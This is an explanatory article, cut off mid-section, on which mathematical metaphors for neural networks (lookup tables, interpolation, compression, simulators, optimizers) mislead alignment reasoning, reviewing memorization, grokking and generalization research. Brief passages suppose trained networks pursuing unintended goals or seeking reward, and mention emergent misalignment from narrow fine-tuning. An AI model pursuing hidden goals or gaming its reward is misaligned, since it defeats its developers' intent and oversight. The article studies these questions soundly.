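# Which mathematical metaphors for neural networks have misled alignment reasoning

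## What a framing of a neural network is and how it can mislead

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. The networks behind the chatbots and AI agents of the 2020s have billions of them. Nobody can inspect that many weights and tell what the function will do, so researchers often reason about a network through a picture of something they understand better, such as a table of stored answers, a curve through data points or an agent with a goal. A framing is a picture of this kind used to predict how a network will behave. Framings matter a good deal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, because many of its arguments concern systems that nobody has built yet. Some framings have led to good predictions, some to bad ones, and a few to both, depending on the question.

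### What a network is and how training changes it

A network takes in a list of numbers x and produces another list. Between the two stand layers. A simple layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights W, adds a further list of weights b, and passes each result through a fixed bend σ, for example one that turns every negative number into zero:

h = σ(Wx + b)

The result h becomes the input of the next layer. Without the bends, any stack of layers would collapse into a single multiplication and addition, and the network couldn't represent curved or branching relationships. A language model is a network that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Modern language models use a design called the Transformer, in which "attention" layers let earlier text alter the numbers that stand for each token. *Understanding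 Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "bat", whose numbers may start out with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing. For a language model the loss is the average surprise at the next token. Writing θ for all the weights together and T for the number of tokens, it is

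L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of one in a hundred it adds about 4.6. Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and the training program moves every weight a small step the other way:

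θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this update over many batches of text. The rule has no term for knowledge, understanding or goals. If the finished network has any of these, they arose either because they helped lower the loss or as a by-product of something that did.

Developers apply the procedure in stages. Pre-training runs it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as instructions paired with good answers. Fine-tuning can use the same loss as pre-training.

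Reward training works differently. The model writes an output y in response to a prompt x, and a grader (a person, a second model that imitates human raters, or a program that checks the answer) assigns it a score R(y). In the simplest version the update is

θ ← θ + η R(y) ∇log p(y | x; θ)

so that outputs with high scores become more probable and outputs with negative scores less so. In pre-training the text comes from outside and the model learns to match it, whereas here the model supplies the text and only the score comes from outside. Whether a system trained this way ends up seeking the score is a long-running dispute of its own.

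Engineers know a network's arithmetic exactly and chose its loss themselves. Yet Keller and Eisenmann point out that people still fail to predict many abilities of language models from the objective, the data and the architecture. People use framings to fill this gap in understanding.

### Five common framings

Five pictures recur in the alignment literature, each addressed to a different question.

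- The lookup table is a picture of what a network stores. Training writes answers into the weights, and the network can return only what training put there.
- How does a network handle new cases? On the interpolation picture it fits a smooth surface through its training examples, so it should do well between them and poorly beyond them.
- The compression picture concerns what training rewards. Predicting text well and squeezing it into few bits are mathematically the same task, which invites the thought that a language model is a shrunken copy of its text, or else a set of rules for regenerating it.
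- The simulator picture is about what the output represents. A model that can predict the writing of millions of people can continue a text as any of them, so its answers may be the lines of a character and tell little about the network that produced them.
- The optimizer picture is about what the system pursues. Training that selects for high scores might produce a network that itself searches for actions that serve some goal, possibly a goal its developers never intended.

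The five framings address different questions, so all of them could be partly right about the same network. A model might compress its training text by learning to simulate the writers, and one of the simulated writers might pursue a goal. Two framings compete only where one makes a discriminating prediction, meaning it predicts a result that the other rules out.

### Theorems, regularities and metaphors

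A sentence that begins "neural networks are just…" can express a theorem about networks, a measured regularity or a metaphor. These can sound alike, but they deserve very different amounts of trust.

Neural networks can provably approximate any continuous function. The theorem is that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any margin of error ε above zero, some network with enough units stays within ε of that function over the whole region. This guarantees that suitable weights exist. It doesn't establish whether gradient descent will find them, whether a finite set of examples is enough to distinguish that function from others, or how the network behaves outside the region. Polynomials have the same property, so the property alone doesn't show that a model can hold a conversation.

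Measured regularities come from experiments and hold for the systems measured. One case in Keller and Eisenmann concerns tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In 2024, Chen and colleagues wrote new tests that could not have been in the models' training data. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored about ten percentage points below people. The trend with size is a useful finding, but it would be a mistake to read GPT-4's ten-point gap as a limit on language models.

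"Stochastic parrot" and "blurry JPEG of the web", two popular descriptions of language models, are metaphors. No measurement establishes them, though measurements can provide evidence for or against what people infer from them. Most framings mix the three kinds of statement. The compression picture, for instance, combines a theorem (prediction and compression are equivalent) with a metaphor (the blurry copy), and people can easily treat the metaphor as being as certain as the theorem.

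### What carries over from the familiar object

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse used terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes to distinguish what a comparison does and doesn't justify believing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, the positive analogy between two things consists of the features they share, the negative analogy of the features they don't share, and the neutral analogy of the features not yet known to be shared or not. For example, gas molecules and billiard balls both have mass (positive), but only billiard balls have colours (negative). Whether the two collide in the same way was once an open question worth investigating (neutral).

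A lookup table has all three kinds of analogy with a trained network. The positive analogy is that both stay fixed once built and give the same output for the same input every time (for a language model, the same probabilities). The negative analogy is that a table has no answer for an entry it lacks, while a network computes some output for every input of the right form. Someone might argue that a language model cannot solve a type of problem missing from its training data, because a lookup table could not. This argument relies on the neutral analogy. It assumes that networks share this limitation because they share other features with tables, though nobody has yet established that they do.

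The neutral analogy also makes a framing useful, because it suggests what to look for. According to the encyclopedia's entry on *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Hesse considered a guess of this kind reasonable only if the known similarities are causally linked to the predicted one, and no essential feature of the familiar object is already known to fail in the new case. The entry finds the causal condition too strict, partly because it would rule out analogies within mathematics, but something like it is still needed. Swans of the same colour and line segments of the same length obey the same formal rules, such as that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that line segments of equal length do too.

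The swan example applies directly to neural networks because most mathematical framings of them are what Hesse called formal analogies, comparisons that rest on shared equations. We can infer from such an analogy whatever follows from the equations, but we can't assume that everything else true of the more familiar object is also true of the network.

Philosophers disagree about how much support even a good analogy can give a hypothesis. Hesse thought that some analogies could confirm one, while Paul Bartha holds that they can only make it plausible enough to be worth testing. Benjamin Franklin's practice fits Bartha's view. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he guessed that it would also attract lightning and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Similarly, Windows on Theory's *Metaphors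 for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) welcomes metaphors as aids to intuition but distrusts any claim that AI will certainly cause something because it is just like something else.

A misleading analogy can guide research for a long time before anyone notices. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light atoms give off for the patterns of a vibrating fork. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because researchers keep producing data that conform to it.

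### Three ways of being misled

A name can imply a property that nobody has tested. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked the habit of giving parts of a program names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names the main loop "understand" has assumed what the program was meant to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends the complaint to benchmarks. Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures, and when a program gets a high score, headlines announce that computers read better than people.

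Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, applies McDermott's argument to alignment research. His long list of suspect terms includes "agent", "optimization pressure", "simplicity prior" and "discount rate". In reinforcement learning, the discount rate is a number in the training program that makes later rewards count for less in the updates. The phrase makes it easy to assume that the trained network will also care less about the future, and at the same rate. Turner recommends thinking in longer and duller phrases, at least in private, and suspects that much of the case for catastrophic AI accidents rests on word games.

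Several researchers who replied agreed that the words are suggestive but rejected that conclusion. One observed that people who write "expectation" in a technical argument generally mean a weighted average over a probability distribution, not an inner anticipation. On this view, it is better to check an argument by replacing the suspect word with its long definition and seeing whether any step fails. Another respondent warned of the opposite mistake of replacing a word with a more precise phrase that means something different, such as replacing "agency" with "trained by reinforcement learning".

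The critics seem right that a loaded word doesn't by itself make an argument bad. But their defence only covers careful writers, and less careful people repeat the same arguments. One of the critics conceded that only a handful of people understand the arguments for AI risk well enough to avoid being misled by such words.

Outside research, people rarely repeat the definitions when they use these metaphors. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors in AI policy, collects 55 of them. The review suggests that a policymaker who thinks of AI as a pattern-matcher will notice bias and fundamental limits, while one who thinks of the same technology as an optimization process will worry that the system pursues the wrong target. It also cites a 2011 experiment that suggests how large such effects are. People who read about crime as a "virus" were more likely to favour public-health measures than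 people who read about it as a "beast", but a majority of both groups favoured law-and-order policies.

In *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) worries that talking about AI as a mind makes people more willing to replace human counsellors with chatbots, according to Neil Selwyn's summary in *AI … Minding Our Language*, a post on the National Education Policy Center's site.

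**Training and its product.** The loss describes how the weights came to change, but people often mistake it for a description of the finished system. A base model is trained only to predict the next word, but it does not follow that it can only repeat patterns from its data. Keller and Eisenmann trace that inference to misconceptions about how optimization works. Inferring that a system wants reward because training selected for high reward makes the same mistake. Two functions that give identical outputs on every training example have the same training loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. A description of the loss alone therefore cannot settle how the network generalizes, that is, how it behaves on inputs that were not in the training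 data.

People can also keep a framing by stretching it to fit every result. In one classic test of theory of mind, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that the character expects chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman altered the story by making the bag transparent, so that the character can see the popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann report many cases in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, passed the original test and failed the altered one. Somebody who holds that language models merely match patterns can say that the model passed the first test because it had memorised the story, and failed the second because the story had changed. If the model had passed both, they could say that it had memorised a more general pattern. Because the framing can explain any of these results, none of them is evidence for it.

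Pi and colleagues offered a more useful explanation of the same failures, proposing that the models could represent beliefs but had a poor grasp of what transparency means for someone looking at a bag. If so, stating that the character can see the contents should remove the errors, and it did remove many of them. The hint comes close to giving away the answer, so someone who attributes the failures to pattern-matching still has a reply. But they now have to specify which hints should help and which should not, and an experiment can test that.

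## Lookup tables: can a network return only what it has stored?

A lookup table is a list of inputs, each paired with one output. A program that uses the table finds the row that exactly matches its input and returns the output stored there. People who say that language models only repeat, retrieve or "parrot" their training data usually borrow only part of this idea.

A language model can't be a literal lookup table, because the table would be too large to store. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table with one row for every possible text of 20 tokens, roughly a sentence, would have 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ rows. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model with a trillion parameters (weights) can hold about 450 gigabytes if each stores about 3.6 bits, a measured figure explained below. If it could use all 16 bits in which computers commonly keep a weight, it would hold two terabytes.

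Most of those texts are gibberish, but even a table with rows only for texts that occurred in training wouldn't fit in the network. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model has room for one bit per 520 tokens, but recording just one token takes a full bit even if a reader would guess it correctly half the time.

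In practice, people defend a weaker claim, that a model stores fragments of its training text and answers by retrieving and recombining them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes lawsuits in which authors call the models giant copy machines that recombine stored works, while the companies reply that the models contain only "statistical correlations".

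The weaker claim rules out more if fragments must be larger. If single words count, every novel is a recombination of stored fragments, and the claim excludes nothing. To exclude anything, it has to be about longer passages or answers. It would then mean that a model can solve a problem only if its training text contained the solution or large pieces of it.

### What "stochastic parrot" meant

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the best-known statement of the idea, defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it observed in training, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, told Tech Brew (2021) that the metaphor was about people not being fooled. She said readers supply the meaning when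 they see fluent English, and so think the computer has said something.

People later used the phrase without its definition. An account of a Word of the Year event, quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, explains it as the sceptics' term for models that cannot understand language and "parrot back plausible-sounding synthetic text". The first half of that explanation matches the 2021 paper, which flatly denies that language models understand anything. But the paper doesn't describe models as playing back whole texts, and stitching sequences together can produce sentences nobody has written before.

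Bender and colleagues thought that a large language model might manipulate linguistic form well enough to "cheat its way through" tests meant to require understanding. They therefore didn't predict that models would fail such tests either, and test scores are little evidence for or against their view.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes some testable claims. It argues that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and couldn't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Here the paper treats a description of the training as a description of the finished network. It also makes a claim about mechanism, that a language model stitches together sequences from its training data. If that is right, the text a model produces should depend mainly on documents that contain similar text.

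### How much a network can memorize

When a model produces a sentence from its training data, it may have memorized the sentence or it may have worked it out. Morris and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" A model that gives the right 31-digit answer might have stored it, or might be able to multiply. They separate the two by counting bits:

memorized bits = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, model)

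Here H is the length of the shortest description of the text x. The first term is that length given a reference that captures the general patterns, and the second is the length given both the reference and the trained model. Any saving from adding the model must come from information about x in particular. The shortest descriptions are impossible to compute, so the researchers estimate their lengths from the probabilities that the models assign to the text.

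To measure how much a network can store, they trained small Transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences. Random data has no patterns, so a network can lower its loss only by storing the data. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704.

The number of memorized bits rose with the size of the dataset and then stopped rising. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences. Across network sizes, the fitted capacity was 3.64 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These numbers are all lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

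The researchers then trained networks on real web text, which does have patterns. When the text fitted within a network's capacity, the network mostly memorized it. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached that capacity and improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that when a network can no longer store each example separately, it has to share information between examples, and that this sharing is generalization.

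Copying also changed with the size of the training set. With very small sets, the networks could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. With large ones, they completed training sequences about as often as sequences they had never seen, so the remaining successes came from good prediction. This is hard to reconcile with the view that all output is retrieval. However, the result depends on carefully removing duplicates, and the text that developers collect from the internet repeats popular passages many times.

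### Which documents an answer depends on

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested retrieval more directly by examining which training documents had affected particular answers. They used two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents sampled from the models' pre-training data.

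The obvious method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see whether its answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that 5 million times, so the researchers estimated the effect with a tool from statistics, the influence function:

influence of x ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

In this formula, f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and ∇L(x) describes how document x pushes the weights. H now stands for the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights would move in response. A high score means counting the document more heavily in training would have made the answer more probable.

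Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions that required doing simple arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents |
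|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The retrieval picture, then, describes factual questions fairly well. For reasoning questions, the influential documents tended to show how to do the task. Documents giving the slope formula in code or mathematics were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that had different numbers, while different factual questions mostly had different influential documents.

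The researchers checked whether the answers to the reasoning questions were missing from the sample. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found worked steps in documents that had not ranked among the top 500. They found a complete answer for only one question, though they expected their keyword search to have missed some answers.

The study's main weakness is its sample, which covers a small part of the pre-training data. Rare documents outside it could have mattered more, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for sums as common as these. They don't claim that models never retrieve answers when reasoning. They also left out fine-tuning, and some of the overlap between questions came from the format of the worked steps.

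A model that stores the slope formula and can apply it to new numbers will return answers that nobody put into it. A defender of retrieval can reply that the formula is itself a stored fragment. That seems reasonable, but it is inconsistent with the claim that a network can return only what it has stored.

### Grokking: from stored sums to computed ones

With real language, it's hard to be sure that an answer is absent from the training data, but researchers can be sure with modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 passes 113 with 37 left over. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Researchers can train a small Transformer on half of these pairs and test it on the other half.

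In many such experiments, the network soon gets every training sum right but still fails on the held-out ones, as a lookup table would. The researchers keep training it on the same examples, and much later its accuracy on the held-out sums climbs to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues reported this delayed improvement, called grokking, in 2022. The training data included no new sums, so the network must have found another way to produce the answers.

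Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered such networks in 2023 and found that they had learned to add by rotating around a circle.

1. The network turns each number a into a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113 for some whole number k, and records the angle's cosine and sine.
2. It multiplies these values together to get the angle of the sum, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
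3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. It does this for several values of k and adds up the scores, which makes the right answer stand out from its rivals.

With k = 1, 100 is 100/113 of a turn and 50 is 50/113 of a turn. Together they make one full turn and 37/113 of another. A full turn changes nothing, so the network outputs 37 without having a separate entry for 100 + 50.

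This machinery forms before accuracy on the held-out sums improves, as Song and Ye (2026) note in their review of earlier work in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* One explanation for the delay is that the network learns to memorize faster than it learns to compute, but needs smaller weights to compute. Training usually includes weight decay, which steadily pushes all weights towards zero, so the network eventually shifts from memorizing to computing.

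It would be natural to combine this with the capacity results and conclude that a network memorizes whenever it has the room. Song and Ye found otherwise. They trained two-layer Transformers of many sizes, mainly on modular division. With a clock of 113 hours, the answers to the training half amount to about 43,000 bits. Networks of this design stored about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorizing the answers should take some 55,000 parameters. (The gap between 0.785 and 3.64 shows how much capacity depends on the design and the training, and that the 450 gigabytes above are a rough figure.)

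The smallest networks that succeeded had slightly fewer parameters than that. Somewhat larger ones could have memorized all the answers but still generalized immediately. The networks consistently memorized first and generalized later only above a certain size.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and generalizing. For each network size, they measured how long it takes to learn division and how long it takes to memorize an equal amount of random data. Larger networks do both faster, but memorizing speeds up more. Across ten clocks of different lengths, the size at which memorizing overtakes generalizing closely tracked the size at which grokking began, although it was typically about 48% too high. Extended to longer clocks, the fitted curves implied that no network of any size would grok consistently above about 168 hours. None did at 193, 197 and 199 hours, but there were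 five exceptions between 173 and 191.

These are tiny networks on a task with a short exact rule, and most of language has no such rule. Still, they show that ordinary training can turn a network that behaves like a lookup table into one that computes the answer, and that it can also produce a computing network without the table-like stage. Either kind of network can be perfectly accurate on the training data.

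### Where the table picture predicts well

The lookup-table picture is most clearly right about verbatim recall. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on 200 books. They slid a window along each book, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. Even a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time, so this threshold is not as low as it sounds.

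Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few titles. It had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel, and it wrote out the *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word when prompted with the first few words of the first chapter.

Because results are so uneven, Lemley and Cooper (2026) warn in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* against any general statement about how much AI models memorize. Memorization rates across a large collection of text can be very low. For code, *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that for 0.5% of functions, one model produced a nearly verbatim copy and a comparison model did not. A smaller model trained on the same data memorized up to 50% less.

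How often a model copies its training data also depends heavily on the prompt. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), a model given the beginning of a training document copied at least 50 consecutive tokens from its training data in 13.6% of its outputs. With generic prompts, only about one output in 10,000 was a complete copy of that length. So a model can store a lot of text that it rarely reproduces in ordinary use.

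The table picture is also useful for interpreting benchmarks, because a high score may reflect recall if the test questions were in the training data. Ruis and colleagues cite several studies that found many common benchmarks heavily contaminated. They also cite evidence that rephrased test questions in the training data can raise scores, and that the usual checks miss them because they look for matching strings of words.

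Errors on altered questions support the same conclusion. Examples include the "transparent bag" version of the popcorn story and altered riddles. In one traditional riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "he's my son", although the boy's father is elsewhere. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When people rewrote the riddle to state that the surgeon was the father, some chatbots of 2024 still answered "the mother".

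GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by researchers at Apple, made such alterations systematically by turning school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates with changeable names and numbers. Scores generally fell when the numbers changed, though only slightly for the strongest models. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores more. For example, when a problem gave the number of kiwis someone had picked and mentioned that five of them were rather small, some models subtracted five from the total.

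A table of stored answers would have scored close to zero on the new numbers, and the models did far better. The kiwi mistake looks more like a habit learned from school problems, where every number is usually needed. It supports a weaker claim, which Ruis and colleagues find throughout the research on brittle reasoning, that models do better on kinds of problems that were common in their training data.

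These scores are out of date, since models have now reached expert level in contest and research mathematics. No training text contains the proof of an open problem, so a model that proves one can't have retrieved it. Most proofs by mathematicians recombine known steps, so describing a model's proof that way doesn't imply any limit on what the model can do.

### Does a system of stored answers pose no risk from planning?

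If a model only retrieves, the argument goes, it can't work out a new way to get something done, so nobody need worry about it making dangerous plans. This inference is tempting for anyone who takes the metaphor literally, but Bender and colleagues did not make it. The harms they expected, such as amplified prejudice, misplaced trust and deliberate misuse, need no planning by the model, and they didn't discuss whether planning was possible.

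Even a real lookup table can defeat an opponent. Chess programs can use endgame tablebases, which list the best move for every position with up to seven pieces. From some positions, a program that only looks up moves can force checkmate over hundreds of moves, against any defence. It does no planning during the game, because the planning took place when people computed the table. A language model's training text also contains many plans that people have written down, so a system that could only retrieve and adapt them might still do harm.

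A lookup table can't handle a situation it has no row for. The experiments on slopes and modular arithmetic suggest that language models don't share this reassuring limit, at least not in general, since the networks applied a learned procedure to cases that weren't in their training data. Arithmetic is very different from planning, so the experiments undercut one reason for thinking that models cannot plan, but they don't show how well models plan or whether they have any aims of their own.

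### Can developers patch bad outputs one at a time?

Editing one row of a lookup table leaves every other row unchanged. If networks worked this way, correcting one answer would neither damage nor improve any other. Developers could correct bad answers as they turned up, and the system would get steadily safer.

A network's outputs all depend on the same weights. When developers train on a correction x with step size η, some other output f(x′) changes by approximately

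−η ∇f(x′) · ∇L(x)

This is zero only if the two gradients are orthogonal. The influence results give an idea of how often they aren't, because the same documents affected many slope questions. A network that has grokked addition has no entry for 100 + 50 that anyone could edit without affecting other sums. This sharing can help, as when training a model to refuse some harmful requests teaches it to refuse others. But fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example sometimes produces broadly harmful behaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

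Developers would also have to find the bad outputs first, and they can test only a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Bender and colleagues point out that audits for prejudice are similarly limited, because the automatic tools that score text for toxicity are unreliable and auditors have to know in advance which groups and kinds of insult to look for.

Patching works best where a network is most like a table. For example, a filter can block a known passage of a novel. But Lemley and Cooper point out that models can sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of works that nobody can extract exactly, and an exact-match filter would miss those copies. Further training doesn't reliably remove memorized text either. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, continued pre-training on a mixture that was one-third old data lowered the share of outputs with long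 copied passages only from 13.6% to 11.4%.

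## Interpolation: can a network go beyond its training data?

A curve through data points gives a value everywhere, unlike a lookup table. If a thermometer reads 10 degrees at noon and 14 at two o'clock, a straight line through the two readings gives 12 degrees at one o'clock, which is probably about right. The same line gives 34 degrees at midnight, which is probably far too high. Estimating between known points is interpolation, and estimating outside them is extrapolation. People who say that neural networks "only interpolate" usually mean that networks are reliable between their training examples and useless beyond them, so they can't produce anything new.

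With one dimension it's obvious what "between" means. Image classifiers and language models work with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and there researchers use "interpolation" in at least three ways:

- A new input is an interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point.
- A model interpolates if it fits every training example exactly, so that its training loss is zero.
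- A method interpolates if it predicts a new case from the labels of the training cases closest to it. This is similarity-based interpolation.

The meanings of "interpolation" are easy to confuse. Many image networks reach zero training loss, but that doesn't mean they label new images by their similarity to training images.

### Inside the convex hull

In a plane, the convex hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point x lies inside it if x is a weighted average of the training points:

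x = a₁x₁ + … + a_N x_N, where every aᵢ ≥ 0 and the aᵢ add up to 1

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, asked how often new data meet this definition. They begin with a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Suppose N training points and one new point come at random from a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that the new point falls inside the hull goes to one if N is above the following threshold and to zero if N is below it:

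N = 2^(d/2) / d

With d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ training examples. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, and its threshold has more than 450 digits. The theorem describes a limit, so these figures are rough, but no dataset will come close to the second.

Real photographs, unlike points spread throughout a ball, vary in a limited number of ways, such as lighting and angle, so they may lie on a low-dimensional surface where interpolation is easier. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with points on a one-dimensional curve that winds through a high-dimensional space, and the number of examples needed still grew exponentially. This happens because the curve bends. However many points we mark on a circle, for example, the polygon that joins them contains no other point of the circle. The number of examples needed depends on the dimension of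 the smallest flat space that holds the data, which can be much higher than the dimension of the surface itself.

Perhaps interpolation happens inside the network, in the lists of numbers (embeddings) it computes from each image. The researchers took 512-dimensional embeddings from an image network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and kept 10, 20 or 30 dimensions chosen at random. The table gives the share of test images whose embeddings fell inside the hull of the training embeddings.

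| Images | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With an untrained network or a random projection, the share of points inside the hull at 30 dimensions ranged from 0 to 22%. Dropping dimensions can move a point into the hull but not out of it, so the shares with all 512 dimensions can't be higher.

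By this definition, image classifiers extrapolate nearly all the time, and they still label most images correctly. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a model will generalize. The definition also doesn't separate careful reasoning from crude copying, because a program that gives each test image the label of the most similar training image is working outside the hull too.

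A safety rule that limits a system to inputs within the range of its training data would exclude almost every input if "range" means the convex hull.

### Fitting the training data exactly

Statisticians used to expect a model that fits every data point exactly, noise included, to predict new data badly. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who found the success of such models disturbing, works through the problem in the notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024). Suppose the true value at some input is μ, and each measurement adds random noise with variance σ². A model that fits the first measurement exactly predicts μ + ε, where ε is that measurement's noise. A second measurement at the same input comes out at μ + ε′, so the expected squared error is

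E[(ε′ − ε)²] = 2σ²

Even somebody who knew μ would have an error of σ², so memorizing the noise only doubles the error. Similarly, Cover and Hart showed much earlier that, with enough data, a program that copies the label of the nearest example makes at most about twice as many errors as the best possible rule.

The calculation gives 2σ² for every model that fits the data exactly. As Shalizi points out, it doesn't distinguish between these models, though some do much better than others on new inputs. A network can even reach zero loss when there is nothing general to learn. In a 2016 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on randomly assigned labels. Networks that generalize well when trained on true labels fitted the random ones too.

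Large language models mostly don't interpolate in this sense. Morris and colleagues' capacity figures show that the models have far too little room to memorize their training text, so their loss on it can't get near zero.

### Predicting by similarity

People who deny that a network can produce anything new usually mean that it is limited to cases similar to its training data. François Chollet, an AI researcher, gave this idea an influential form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines "local generalization" as the ability to handle new cases of a familiar task after seeing a dense sample of examples. Broader kinds of generalization involve situations that neither the system nor its developers anticipated. Chollet had already argued that deep learning achieves only the local kind, because a network is a smooth transformation fitted to its examples.

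Chollet also proposed a test, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to another grid. Each test puzzle has its own rule, so similarity to earlier puzzles should help little.

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, put the case for similarity mathematically in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine is a method that predicts by comparing a new input with all the training inputs:

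f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and aᵢ is the weight of training example i. To turn a network into this form, Domingos follows its output on x through training. Each small step on example xᵢ changes that output in proportion to ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ), the kind of product that decides whether correcting one answer also changes another. Adding up these products over all of training gives a kernel:

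K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇f(x; θ(t)) · ∇f(xᵢ; θ(t)) dt

Here θ(t) denotes the weights at time t, b is the output before training, and aᵢ reflects how wrong the network was on example i during training. The equation is exact for infinitely small steps and approximate for the finite steps used in practice.

This result leaves open whether a network has learned a general rule or only compares new cases with old ones, because it applies to any network that learned by plain gradient descent, including one that has grokked modular addition. Domingos's kernel also differs from that of an ordinary kernel machine, where people choose the measure of similarity before they see any data. His depends on the network's own gradients throughout training, and it counts two inputs as similar if training on one moved the answer to the other. The weights aᵢ also vary with x, as Domingos acknowledges.

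To test whether networks go beyond similarity, we need a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on what the network learned.

### A rule with one entry missing

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used a task where similarity provably gives the wrong answer. The task is based on a one-dimensional cellular automaton, which is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed rule. In the main experiment, a cell's next value is the XOR, or parity, of its own value and those of its two neighbours. The next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1, and 0 otherwise.

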